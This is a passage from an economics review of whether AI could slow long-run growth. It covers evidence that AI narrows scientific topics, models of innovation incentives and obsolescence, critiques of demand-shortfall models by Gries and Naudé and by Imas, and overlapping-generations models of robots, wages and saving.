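The gain from better access is much smaller at β = 3.1, a value outside the range of 0 to 1 that this model allows. Lowering β from 3.1 to 3.0 would raise growth from 0.32% to 0.33%. The mechanism is plausible, but AI would have to remove most of the difficulty of research to have a large effect on long-run growth.

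In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) break research into stages and argue that AI helps much more with some than with others. Tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, help greatly with design, but AI contributes less to finding good questions. They treat human judgement as indispensable, especially where data are scarce. They also find that better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists are experts in using it.

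### Does AI narrow science in practice?

The largest study suggests that scientists who use AI concentrate on fewer topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts identified about 311,000 papers that had used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Experts checked a sample of its classifications.

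To compare topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to place every paper in a mathematical space where similar papers are close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

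Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where scientists sometimes do very similar work without knowing about each other. They found that scientists used AI disproportionately in areas with abundant data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference to how much they used it.

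AI looks very attractive for an individual scientist. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who did not. Some of the difference may reflect which scientists choose to use AI, although it remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, and if scientists write them in addition to their other work, science still covers as many topics as before. The measure also depends on the most distant paper in each batch, and papers that mention neural networks in their abstracts may look alike even if they study different things. Most of the data predate large language models, and Hao and colleagues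 say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Other evidence points in the opposite direction. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to contain more unusual combinations of ideas and more new objects of study, and attracts more citations. The results are strongest where scientists adapt AI creatively to their own field. Both studies could be right, because papers can be individually original and still cluster around the same few subjects.

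*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. AlphaFold suddenly provided predicted structures for proteins that had none, which made these neglected proteins easier to study. Basic research on them then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins whose structures scientists already knew. Hill and Stein haven't found a similar shift in early drug development so far, so the broader basic research may take years to affect the economy, if it does at all.

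The AlphaFold result fits Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists use AI where there are data. AI that analyses existing data attracts researchers to well-studied areas, but AI that produces information about neglected areas can draw them there instead. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which traces the use of AI in 46 fields since 1960, warns that research may also narrow if researchers choose topics because AI is fashionable and easy to apply to them, rather than because the topics matter.

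Even if science did narrow, the effect on growth might be small. Suppose that studying a 4.63% narrower range of topics wastes 4.63% of research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the stock of ideas would end up about 1.5% smaller, but its long-run growth rate would not change. The loss could be much larger if some of the neglected topics would have led to new fields, and that loss would not show up in any measure of average breadth.

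### If AI does the creative step

Mi and colleagues assume that only people can turn condensed knowledge into fundamentally new ideas, though they write that AI may also help with this creative step. In 2026, AI systems proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, so the assumption no longer holds for at least that field.

Their trap would probably disappear with this change, because it comes from the limits of the human brain. An AI researcher could probably handle far more knowledge at once and wouldn't need another AI to condense it so heavily. If there were no upper limit, research productivity would keep rising with x. With constant research effort, growth would then explode if it started above m/ν and fall to zero if it started below.

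The model of distant ideas applies much better to a world where AI does all the research. In that model, firms choose nearby ideas because they fear competition, not because AI lacks creativity. They would still face that choice if their research were fully automated, as long as rivals could use similar AI to build on their discoveries.

Knowledge collapse depends on whether AI can add reliable general knowledge without people. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI that can do this in an extension, and give formal proof checking as an example because a computer can verify the result. In that case, shared knowledge never falls to zero. If Σ² is 0.1, AI discoveries that add 0.1 to X each period keep X at about 0.95 even if people learn nothing. Discoveries that add 10 keep X at 6.2, compared with a maximum of 10.

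Acemoglu and colleagues show that more accurate advice from AI reduces shared knowledge if the rate of AI discovery stays the same. But the advances that improve AI's advice are likely to help it discover more too, so shared knowledge could rise even as people learn less. This is most plausible in mathematics and programming, where computers can check much of the work. In medicine, it can take years to find out whether a treatment works, and AI that learns from its own unverified output may repeat its mistakes.

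An AI system may also contain enough general medical knowledge to recommend the right treatment to a doctor who has forgotten that knowledge. This undermines the assumption that specific advice is useless to someone without general knowledge. Human knowledge could then shrink without reducing output, as long as people don't need it to notice the AI's mistakes.

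## Weaker incentives to innovate and faster obsolescence

Firms pay for research only if they expect to profit from it, however productive AI makes their researchers. A firm with a better product earns extra profit until a rival copies it or brings out something better. AI makes the product cheaper to develop, but it also helps the rival, so the profit may not last as long.

### What an innovation is worth

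Suppose a new product earns the same profit every year until a rival displaces it. If r is the interest rate and x is the yearly chance of displacement, then

value of an innovation = profit/(r + x).

At r = 5% and x = 5%, a product that earns $1 million a year is worth $10 million and lasts 20 years on average. If AI raises x to 20%, the average life drops to five years and the value falls 60%, to $4 million. Research costs would also have to fall 60% to keep the incentive as strong as before.

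This alone doesn't mean that growth slows. If rivals displace the product with better ones, x is also the rate of innovation. Say a new product costs $10 million to develop. Firms start new projects until an innovation is worth what it costs, which happens at x = 5%. If AI cuts the cost to $4 million, x rises to 20%. The economy then gets four times as many innovations, and each is worth 60% less because innovation has sped up.

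Imitation is more harmful, since a copy ends the innovator's profit without improving the product. If m is the yearly chance of imitation, the value of an innovation becomes profit/(r + x + m). At a development cost of $10 million, an m of 5% stops innovation. At $4 million, x and m add up to 20%, so innovation is still faster than before AI as long as m is below 15%. For AI to slow growth this way, it has to help imitators much more than it helps innovators.

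### Imitation and market structure

Aghion and colleagues expect AI to make reverse engineering easier, but they don't think imitation is always bad for innovation. In an industry with little imitation, a somewhat greater threat of being copied pushes the leading firms to innovate to stay ahead. Copying discourages them only when it becomes too fast or too common. The formula leaves out the incentive to stay ahead because it treats profit as fixed.

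Firms could also respond by patenting less, since imitators can learn from a patent how an invention works. Trade secrets would protect the innovator's profit but slow the spread of knowledge. Online platforms pose a separate problem because their owners hold data that new competitors lack. The owners can also charge high fees to the businesses that use the platform, which leaves those businesses with less to gain from innovating.

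Information technology is a precedent. Aghion and colleagues describe work by Salomé Baslandze, who found that information technology helped firms learn from one another but also made it easier for them to take each other's business. She estimates that it would have sped up US productivity growth much more without the second effect.

In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues present a model in which AI ends growth. In the model, every innovation takes two steps. Machines first help produce a new general technology, and then people have to develop a product that uses it. They conclude that if AI makes the first step instantaneous, human research is no longer profitable and growth falls to zero.

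The model's own equations don't give this result. In them, an innovator keeps earning profits after the next technology arrives and loses them only when somebody turns that technology into a product. Because this takes time, human research keeps some value however fast the machines are.

In an example with an interest rate of 5%, each innovation raises productivity by 20% and output rises with the square root of labour. If everyone did research, a new product would arrive every five years on average. When the machine step takes ten years, 75% of people do research while the economy waits for a product, and growth is 1.1% a year. When the machine step takes no time, only 43% do research, but growth is 1.6% a year. These research shares are unrealistically high, but the example shows that AI can weaken the incentive for human research and raise growth at the same time.

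Growth would fall to zero if each new technology eliminated existing profits as soon as it arrived, perhaps because customers stopped buying and waited for the next product. Aghion and colleagues point out two ways growth could continue even then. AI might learn to do the second step as well. And if faster machines cost money, firms would stop paying for them once human research stopped, so the economy would never reach the extreme case.

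### A burst of growth followed by a slowdown

Productivity growth in US manufacturing, trade and services rose from 0.79% a year in 1988–1995 to 2.11% in 1996–2005, and then fell to 0.37% in 2006–2019. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*, link both the burst and the slowdown to the expansion of the most efficient firms. (Philippe Aghion is the only author of this paper who also worked on the AI paper.)

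Some firms, such as Walmart and Amazon, have business methods and logistics that others find hard to copy. In the model, such firms would like to sell many more products, but their overhead costs rise more and more steeply as they add them. Then these costs fall. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues suggested that advances in information technology might be the reason. The consequences come in order:

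1. Efficient firms do more research to enter new markets and take over a larger share of production. Growth is above its old rate for about five years.
2. A firm that develops a better product is now more likely to face an efficient rival, which can sell the older version cheaply.
3. Expected profits fall, so all firms do less research and long-run growth is lower than before.

In the paper, a typical innovation makes a product about 25% better, and efficient firms have costs about 15% lower than ordinary ones. An ordinary firm with a new product can charge about 25% more than its costs if its closest rival is also ordinary, but only 5% more if the rival is efficient. Ordinary firms face efficient rivals more often as the top firms' share of sales rises from 46% to 58%.

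As a result, the profit a firm can expect from one more product falls by 13.5%. Research costs the same as before, so r + x must also fall by 13.5%, from 8.9% to 7.7%. The discount rate, which stands in for r, doesn't change, so the whole reduction comes from x, which drops from 3.6% to 2.4% a year. A modest loss of profit therefore eliminates a third of innovation. Products last *longer* in this economy because fewer firms try to replace them.

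Lower overhead costs explain 0.25 percentage points of the 0.42-point fall in growth between the first period and the last, but only about a quarter of the burst of growth in between. After an initial dip, consumption is higher for about 25 years than it otherwise would have been, and lower from then on.

AI could well have a similar effect. It might make managing many products at once much cheaper, and the firms with the best data and operations would probably gain the most. But AI also makes research cheaper, which in this model raises growth without changing the top firms' share. Research costs would only have to fall by 13.5% to bring innovation back to its old rate. AI could plausibly cut them by much more than that in software, though perhaps not in fields that depend on slow experiments.

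The model also assumes that research never gets harder. If it does get harder, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, losing a third of research effort would eventually leave the stock of ideas about 12% smaller than it would otherwise have been, but would not change its long-run growth rate.

### Evidence that research still works

Bloom and colleagues attribute the fall in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find. If firms still find ideas as easily as before, something else must be slowing growth, and using AI to make discovery easier may not remove it.

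To find where the link between research and growth breaks, Fort and colleagues studied separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They combined patent data with records of all US private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. Among firms in the research surveys, doubling research spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s (an elasticity of 0.26 rising to 0.48). Highly cited and "breakthrough" patents showed similar increases.

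Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship didn't weaken either. The growth that patents don't explain did decline, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, but they don't test this.

These results don't show that β is zero, because β concerns percentage growth, not the number of new ideas. A constant number of patents per researcher would be consistent with β = 1. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that many ideas never become patents.

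*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) relates research spending directly to productivity rather than using patents. It uses about 670,000 yearly observations of US factories between 1976 and 2018. A firm that doubled its research spending had about 0.7% higher productivity the next year in the earliest period and 1.3% higher in 2008–2018. Assuming past research loses 15% of its value each year, the yearly return on a dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 to 23.5 cents over the same time.

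Firms should keep investing until this return is no higher than the cost of holding research capital, which is (r + x) times the price of research, where x is the rate at which research becomes obsolete. Because interest rates fell and tax treatment became more generous, Ando and colleagues infer that x must have risen. They also estimated x separately, using how strongly firms cut their own research when rivals did more, and found that it rose from 12.3% to 31.5% a year. At r = 5%, that increase would cut the value of a given profit stream by about 53%.

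Faster obsolescence could explain why research helps firms more than it helps the economy. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals, and Lotus took over its market after 1983. The winning firm gains its rival's customers, but the economy gains only the improvement over the rival's product. In *Obsolete Firms*, Ma measured obsolescence from patent citations and found that firms with obsolete technology later grew much more slowly, especially in competitive markets.

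The estimates of obsolescence are rough, however. Their margins of error overlap, and the estimate for the 1990s is only 8%, so the whole increase came after that. Obsolescence also doesn't seem to explain all of the rise in returns. If we value past research using the estimated rates instead of a fixed 15%, the return rises by more than 40 percentage points, from about 7.5% to about 51%, while obsolescence rises by only 19 points.

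Using obsolescence to explain slow growth has a deeper problem. If rivals displace products two and a half times as often and growth is no faster, each replacement must be a much smaller improvement. That looks a lot like ideas getting harder to find, even if research is more profitable for firms.

### Will AI help the leaders or their challengers?

Slower diffusion is another possible reason why growth fell while research kept producing ideas. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, whose work the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* summarises, show that a slower spread of ideas from the most productive firms to the rest fits several trends in the US economy. Industries have become more concentrated, markups have risen and fewer new firms have entered. In this account, the problem is too little imitation rather than too much. (The article also considers demographic change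 and lobbying by large firms, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that new ideas have become harder to sell.)

If so, AI could help growth by letting other firms catch up with the leaders, as innovators fear. An AI system that teaches an ordinary retailer to run its warehouses as well as Amazon would narrow the efficiency gap in Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues' model, and a smaller gap means faster long-run growth. The effect could be large, since widening the gap by 4% lowers growth by about 0.6 percentage points in their calculations. AI that copies new products as soon as they appear would help much less, because it takes away the reward for developing them.

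Cheap AI may also help new firms to start. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2025) models an economy in which each product gets harder to improve until its maker runs out of ideas and leaves the market. New firms then introduce different products with more room for improvement, and growth continues. If AI uses up the possible improvements to existing products sooner, new products could arrive sooner too. Growth would slow only if new firms couldn't develop them fast enough.

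The size of this effect will depend on access to AI. In the AI paper, Aghion and colleagues expect machines in rich countries to take over learning from the technological frontier. Poorer countries that can't afford these machines would have to assign more of their researchers to it, and could fall further behind.

The factory data also give some reason for caution about new firms. Ando and colleagues found that research raised productivity about twice as much in market leaders as in other firms, and had almost no measurable effect in firms with fewer than 100 employees. The data end in 2018, before small firms could rent AI systems that do much of a research department's work.

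## Slow growth caused by weak consumer demand

In nearly all the models so far, firms can sell everything they produce. Growth theorists usually make this assumption, known as Say's law, because demand shortages tend to be temporary. But AI may shift income from workers, who spend most of their pay, to wealthy owners, who save much more. Firms could then struggle to sell what AI helps them make.

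People usually cite the model in Gries and Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth* (2020) for this argument. An earlier version appears in their *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (2018), and a later one in *The Race of Man and Machine* (2021). In a book chapter based on this work, *Artificial Intelligence, Growth, and Inequality* (2024), Naudé, Gries and Dimitri conclude that explosive growth is unlikely and that AI may instead bring slow growth, rising inequality and "rather full employment".

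### From automation to fewer new products

Firms in the model combine human work and AI into what Gries and Naudé call "human services". Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, so AI takes over more tasks as it improves.

The share of human-service income that goes to ordinary workers is φL (unrelated to the φ in the ideas production function). This share must fall if the elasticity of substitution σ is above 1, but Jones and Tonetti use a much lower value, 0.3. It can also fall when σ is below 1, if AI takes over enough tasks.

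Workers spend all their pay, and nobody else consumes anything. The share of national income that people spend on consumption is therefore the same as the workers' share:

c = φL/(1 + α).

Here α is the weight of intermediate goods, the specialised products that other firms use as inputs, in production. The rest of the income goes to AI providers and investors who finance new products, and both groups save all of it.

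The drop in consumption also reduces incomes. Suppose firms invest $100 and c = 0.6. The $100 becomes somebody's income, and workers receive and spend $60 of it. That $60 is income for others, who spend $36, and so on. The total comes to $250, because each dollar of investment supports 1/(1 − c) dollars of income. Economists call this number the spending multiplier. With α = 1/3, a fall in φL from 0.8 to 0.6 has these effects:

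| | φL = 0.8 | φL = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income (c) | 60% | 45% |
| AI providers' share | 15% | 30% |
| Investors' share | 25% | 25% |
| Spending multiplier | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The same investment now supports 27% less income.

Weaker demand affects growth because an invention contributes nothing until somebody buys it. Gries and Naudé describe this with a matching equation:

new products = (market openings)^γ × (inventions)^(1−γ).

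The exponent γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly market openings affect the number of new products that succeed. If γ = 0.5, a 27% fall in market openings means that 15% fewer new products succeed, even though inventors are as productive as before.

The number of openings depends on how much firms produce. That gives the growth equation

growth rate of output = (k × H_Q)^γ × (growth rate of inventions)^(1−γ),

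where H_Q is the amount of human services that firms use in production and k is a constant. Inventions keep arriving at a rate that the model takes as given, so research never gets harder, but AI doesn't speed it up either.

There is also a feedback loop. Launching a product requires investment, so fewer launches mean less spending, which leaves still fewer openings for the next products. In the simplest version of the model, where customers don't spend money on searching for products, the growth rate ends up proportional to

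(1/(1 − c))^(γ/(1−γ)).

If growth was 2% before φL fell from 0.8 to 0.6, it drops to 1.8% with γ = 0.25, to 1.45% with γ = 0.5 and to 0.8% with γ = 0.75. AI causes this slowdown, which is a growth effect. Gries and Naudé give no estimate of γ.

The same equations also imply a large level effect. With γ = 0.5, investment falls by 27% along with growth, and each dollar of investment supports 27% less income, so output drops by 47%. Spread over 30 years, that drop would take another 2.1 percentage points a year off growth, and the economy would shrink. If a moderate shift in income really reduced output this much, the effect would be hard to miss.

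AI that helps to make discoveries could prevent the slowdown. In this simple version of the model, growth is also proportional to the growth rate of inventions, because launching more products creates more spending. With γ = 0.5, AI would have to raise that rate by about 38% to bring growth back to 2%. The model is therefore better suited to AI that replaces office workers than to AI that does research.

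### Does AI lower growth in this model?

The three papers give different answers, and two of them contain errors that reverse the result:

| Version | Reported effect of AI on growth | Effect with the algebra corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Normally raises it | Lowers it whenever workers' share falls |
| 2020 | Lowers it if AI is advanced and σ is high | Raises it, as long as customers still have search costs to save |
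| 2021 | Raises it, but by less than the technology allows | The same |

The simple version above follows from the equations in the 2018 paper, but Gries and Naudé report there that AI normally raises growth, and that GDP can shrink only if AI and workers are very close substitutes. In calculating AI's effect on growth, they leave out the exponent γ on human services. With it included, the extra human services don't affect growth, because AI lets firms produce more but they can't sell more than demand allows.

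In the 2020 version, customers spend a fraction θ (theta) of their pay on searching for suitable products, which changes the multiplier to 1/(1 − c(1 − θ)). Firms use some of their human services for selling. Gries and Naudé write in the abstract that when σ is high, AI will "unambiguously reduce aggregate demand and slow down GDP growth". In their derivation, however, AI raises supply while weakening demand, and they call the net impact on growth "ambiguous". They then argue that growth is likely to fall if AI is advanced enough and σ is high enough.

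According to their main derivation, growth rises if this sum is positive and falls if it is negative:

percentage change in φL + (H/H_S) × percentage change in H.

H is the total amount of human services and H_S is the part that firms use for selling. If a fifth goes into selling, H/H_S is 5, so a 1% gain in human services outweighs a 4% fall in workers' share. But the proof in the appendix multiplies the wrong term by H/H_S, so the fall in workers' share counts five times instead of the gain in human services. The claim that growth falls depends on this mistake.

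The sum is always positive when the factor is in the right place. Better AI never lowers workers' total pay, measured in human services, so φL can't fall faster than H rises. For example, for φL to drop from 0.8 to 0.6, human services must grow by at least a third.

Growth rises because firms put some of the extra human services into selling. Customers then spend less on searching and have more left to spend on products. This gain can't continue for long, since search costs can't fall below zero. Suppose customers initially spend 5% of their pay on searching, a fifth of human services goes into selling, φL is 0.8, γ is 0.5 and AI is a perfect substitute for workers. Search costs reach zero once AI has raised human services by only about 4%. Beyond that point the equations have no valid solution, and the simple version, in which growth falls, is probably the better guide.

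In their 2021 paper, Gries and Naudé find that growth rises but stays below what the technology would allow, because a growing share of the economy's effort goes into selling. They no longer claim that AI alone lowers growth. In the model, employment stays full despite weak demand because people who aren't needed in production work in sales and marketing.

Growth can still fall in this version if AI makes products cheaper to launch, because firms would then invest less, which would reduce spending. In most growth models, cheaper innovation speeds up growth, but here firms' spending on launches helps keep demand up. Growth could also fall if AI development takes resources away from other kinds of invention, even if demand is strong.

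### Would demand stay weak?

The model's assumptions matter more than its algebra, and most growth economists would dispute them. The easiest to challenge is the assumption that owners consume nothing. Gries and Naudé justify it by letting owners' consumption grow more slowly than the economy, so that its share of income approaches zero. In their model, owners' wealth also grows at the interest rate, so they never spend it. Standard theory rules this out for people who save to consume later.

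In practice, owners do spend. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, judges that rising stock prices have so far done more than AI investment to support US spending.

Yet it makes surprisingly little difference if AI providers and investors spend some of their income. If they spend 20%, total consumption in the example falls from 68% to 56% of income, and the multiplier falls from 3.1 to 2.3, again a drop of 27%. Demand weakens by the same proportion if they spend any other fixed share below 100%, as long as nothing else makes up for what they save.

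In standard growth models, higher investment makes up for weaker consumer demand. Suppose national income is 100, and saving rises from 40 to 55 because workers' share of income has fallen. Saving and investment must eventually be equal. In a standard model, investment rises to 55, total demand stays at 100, and the extra machines raise future output. In Gries and Naudé's model, investment depends only on how many new products firms launch. Even if investment stays at 40, income has to fall to about 73, so that saving 55% of it yields 40.

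The result therefore depends mainly on whether firms find enough worthwhile ways to invest. Models of explosive growth assume that they do. In those models, the owners' savings pay for more machines and AI workers, so the shift in income that slows growth in Gries and Naudé's model would speed it up. Gries and Naudé include only investment in new products and leave out data centres, robots and power stations, which seems a serious omission in a model of AI. Bivens describes AI spending as strong but fragile, and other parts of US GDP as weak.

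Lower prices and interest rates could also restore demand. A shop with unsold stock normally cuts its prices. In the model, firms instead believe that customers don't know enough about their products, so they market them harder until everything sells. Nobody then has a reason to change anything, and a shortage of demand that would otherwise be temporary becomes permanent. Firms may well make this mistake for a year or two, but it seems unlikely that none of them would discover over several decades that cutting prices works better.

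Central banks can also cut interest rates to make investment cheaper, but this may not be enough if rates are already near zero. The 2018 paper points to the debate about "secular stagnation", the idea that rich economies have suffered for decades because people want to save more than firms want to invest. If this is right, a further shift of income towards savers would make the problem worse.

Gries and Naudé also present slow productivity growth, stagnating wages and low unemployment as evidence for their model. But rich countries already had this combination when the first version appeared in 2018, and AI did very little work then. Their explanation includes the slow spread of AI, so it is hard to distinguish their mechanism from the simpler view that AI hadn't yet had much effect.

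Finally, the model has no government. In the example, a transfer of 15% of national income to workers would bring consumption back to 60%. To pay for it, the government would have to take about 27% of the income of AI providers and investors. A tax that large could discourage innovation, but nothing in the model rules it out.

### The 2026 debate about a collapse in demand

The argument reached a much wider audience in February 2026, when the investment research firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay is written as a memo from June 2028 and explores what happens if AI is, as Brady (2026) put it, "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

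*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the scenario in which companies replace office workers with AI, use the savings to buy more AI, and then dismiss more workers. By June 2028 in this scenario, unemployment is 10.2% and US share prices have fallen 38%. People who have lost good salaries can't repay their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts. The doomsday essay calls the remaining output "Ghost GDP" because it benefits the owners of computing power but never circulates among consumers.

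This is a financial crisis over about two years, whereas Gries and Naudé describe slow growth that never ends. Such a crisis could cause a deep recession without changing long-run growth.

In a detailed reply, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argues mainly that AI lowers costs and therefore prices, which makes people's incomes go further. He adds that firms and owners reinvest their profits, spend them or pay them out, and that governments tax them. He argues that the scenario would require wages to collapse and owners to spend none of their income. His point about reinvestment is much stronger than this last claim, which goes too far because demand can also fall if owners spend a little and investment doesn't absorb the rest.

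Flight also expects automation to slow itself down. Replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, and the extra demand would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. This limit may not last, because the supply of computing power is also growing very fast.

His evidence from the labour market is weaker. Job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, and the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. These figures show that no collapse had begun by early 2026, but they are little help in judging a scenario set two years later.

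According to Lichtenberg, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested that an "Engels' pause" could support the essay's scenario. The economic historian Robert Allen uses this term for the decades around 1800 when British wages stagnated while output per person rose. Allen thinks the United States and Britain have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s. Both episodes support the fear that workers may not share in the gains, but they are evidence against a collapse in demand because output kept growing.

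In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas works out what would have to happen for the economy to collapse. He begins with an island where ten owners and 100 workers live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. If machines take over all the work and the workers earn nothing, the island sells only 200 items a day, even though the machines could produce 10,000.

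His model has the same multiplier as Gries and Naudé's, but owners consume too, and everybody does some spending that doesn't depend on income:

output = baseline spending/(1 − average share of income spent).

In his example, workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 20%. Labour receives 60% of all income, so people spend 62% of their income on average. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. AI then reduces labour's share to 5%, and the average share spent drops to 23.5%. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to about 52.

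Imas considers this unlikely because labour's share would have to fall a long way. But in his own example, with baseline spending at 40, output drops below 100 once labour's share falls from 60% to about 57%. If cheaper goods doubled baseline spending, the share would have to fall below 6%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether people run out of things they want to buy.

A three-point fall in labour's share doesn't shrink real economies. Bank of America Institute analysts quoted by Lichtenberg report that labour income has been falling steadily as a share of US GDP, but the economy has still grown. Other spending must have filled the gap, but the basic version of Imas's model includes no investment that could do so.

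He adds investment to the model in what he calls the "stagnation trap". Before AI, firms invest 15% of output. After labour's share collapses, they would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that, and investment stays at 15% of output, output drops to about 37. By the same arithmetic, output would be about 63 if firms invested 40%. But firms invest according to what they expect to sell, so weak demand could reduce investment when more is needed to maintain output.

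Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, but that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. He expects people to keep some work, especially where physical presence or trust matters. He also thinks AI will create new things for rich people to buy, as earlier technologies did with air conditioning and international travel. This is a good reply to the island story, which assumes people can want only fish and coconuts.

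He also expects governments to act before output falls. He prefers a national investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's Permanent Fund, with shares that people can't sell. The fund would have to be enormous, because in his basic example, with labour's share at 5%, people who spend 90% of their income would need dividends worth about 52% of GDP to keep output at 100.

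## Slow growth caused by falling wages and saving

The economy in Gries and Naudé's model slows because the owners of AI save too much, whereas in another group of models the owners save too little. In these models, young people save part of their wages for retirement, and their savings pay for the machines that the next generation works with. If robots hold wages down, the young can't save more than their parents did, and investment stops growing.

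Economists call these overlapping-generations models because workers and retirees live at the same time but get their income from different sources.

### An economy that saves only from wages

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, use a simple version. People work for one period of about 25 years, then retire and spend everything they own. The economy produces

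Y = K^α × (L + P)^(1−α),

where K is traditional capital such as buildings and assembly lines, L is the number of workers and P is the number of robots. A robot does exactly the same work as a person.

Without robots, more capital per worker means higher wages. Once robots are worth buying, savers divide their money so that robots and traditional capital earn the same return. Every new factory then comes with enough robots to staff it, which keeps the amount of equipment per worker or robot constant, and therefore the wage.

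Suppose α = 1/3, the population is constant and people save 37.5% of their wages. A robot costs $250,000 and earns $1 million over a generation, as much as a worker. The economy starts out poor, with $50,000 of capital per worker and no robots. The amounts in the table are per worker and per generation:

| Generation | Wage | Output if people save only from wages | Output if people save from all income |
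|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74m | $1.1m | $1.1m |
| 2 | $1m | $2.1m | $2.7m |
| 3 | $1m | $2.5m | $5.0m |
| 4 | $1m | $2.5m | $8.5m |
| 5 | $1m | $2.5m | $13.7m |

In the third column, the first generation saves $276,000 per worker, enough for the second to buy its first robots. The second and third generations each earn $1 million and save $375,000, and from then on nothing changes. A gift of capital would raise output for only one generation. If the fourth generation had twice as much capital, its output would rise to $4 million, but wages would still be $1 million and the retired owners would spend the extra income, so the fifth generation's output would return to $2.5 million.

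If technology improves for reasons other than automation, output per person grows at the rate of that improvement. This is stagnation in the sense that automation leaves long-run growth unchanged.

### Why saving from capital income changes the result

The last column uses the same technology and the same saving rate, but people also save 37.5% of what their capital earns. Each dollar invested returns $4 over a generation, and people reinvest $1.50 of that. Output therefore ends up growing by 50% per generation, or about 1.6% a year, without any new ideas. Wages still don't rise, and by the fifth generation they make up only 7% of output.

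*A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth* (Prettner, 2017) had already found that automation can sustain growth without technological progress. *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share* (Heer and Irmen, 2019) pointed out that Prettner's analysis wrongly let robots and traditional capital earn different returns. Lasting growth is still possible after this error is corrected, as the example shows.

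The economy stagnates even if people save some of their capital income. Gasteiger and Prettner also consider a version in which people work for two periods, so the middle-aged can reinvest what they earned on earlier savings. Everyone still starts life with nothing and faces the same wage and return as their parents, so each generation accumulates the same amount. Growth can continue only if wealth passes from one generation to the next.

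Gasteiger and Prettner report that bequests make no difference either. This seems to be because their equation has no constant for the overall level of productivity. With α = 1/3, a dollar of investment therefore returns only about 53 cents over a generation, so wealth can't build up however much parents leave. At these values, people in the basic model wouldn't buy robots. With the productivity level in the example, their formulas give lasting growth if people leave 37.5% of their income to their children. In their other version, where parents care about their children's welfare, growth lasts if parents give it at least 42% as much weight as their own.

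The economy in the basic model stagnates at any level of productivity. Gasteiger and Prettner use the model to show that an assumption about saving, which usually matters little in growth models, can determine the result here. They stress that they don't expect automation to cause stagnation and don't consider this model more realistic than the alternative.

### When better robots make an economy poorer

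The robots in the example never improve. If they did, wages could fall instead of staying constant. Trammell and Korinek work through a model by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which equipment and labour have equal weight and the young save half their wages.

In a model economy with a tenth of its capital in robots, a 44% increase in robot productivity lowers wages by 17%, because workers compete with better robots and have less equipment to work with. Output rises by about 4% in the first generation. But the young also save 17% less, and from the next generation on, output is about 7% lower than before the improvement. This is a one-time drop in the level of output, though a series of such improvements would lower it repeatedly.

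If people saved half of all their income instead, the same improvement would *raise* long-run growth from 25% to 50% per generation.

In *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda also find that output rises temporarily, after which wages and consumption may fall. In *Robots*, they find that better robots are more likely to hurt young workers and future generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of the *Robots* model, small improvements in robots reduce people's long-run welfare, while large ones increase it.

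### What a robot tax does

If low wages hold back investment, governments could tax robots and give the money to workers. Gasteiger and Prettner simulate this with robots that are imperfect substitutes for workers (an elasticity of substitution of 2). The tax makes firms buy more traditional machines and fewer robots, which raises wages. Workers save part of the higher wage and part of the transfer, so the next generation has more capital. Beyond a certain rate, the tax discourages investment too much and output falls.

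The best tax rate for people's welfare is 55% of the cost of using a robot, but it raises output by only about 0.1%, and growth still slows to zero. By the model's equations, robots make up less than half a percent of the capital in this simulation, so there is little to tax, which is probably why the gain is so small.

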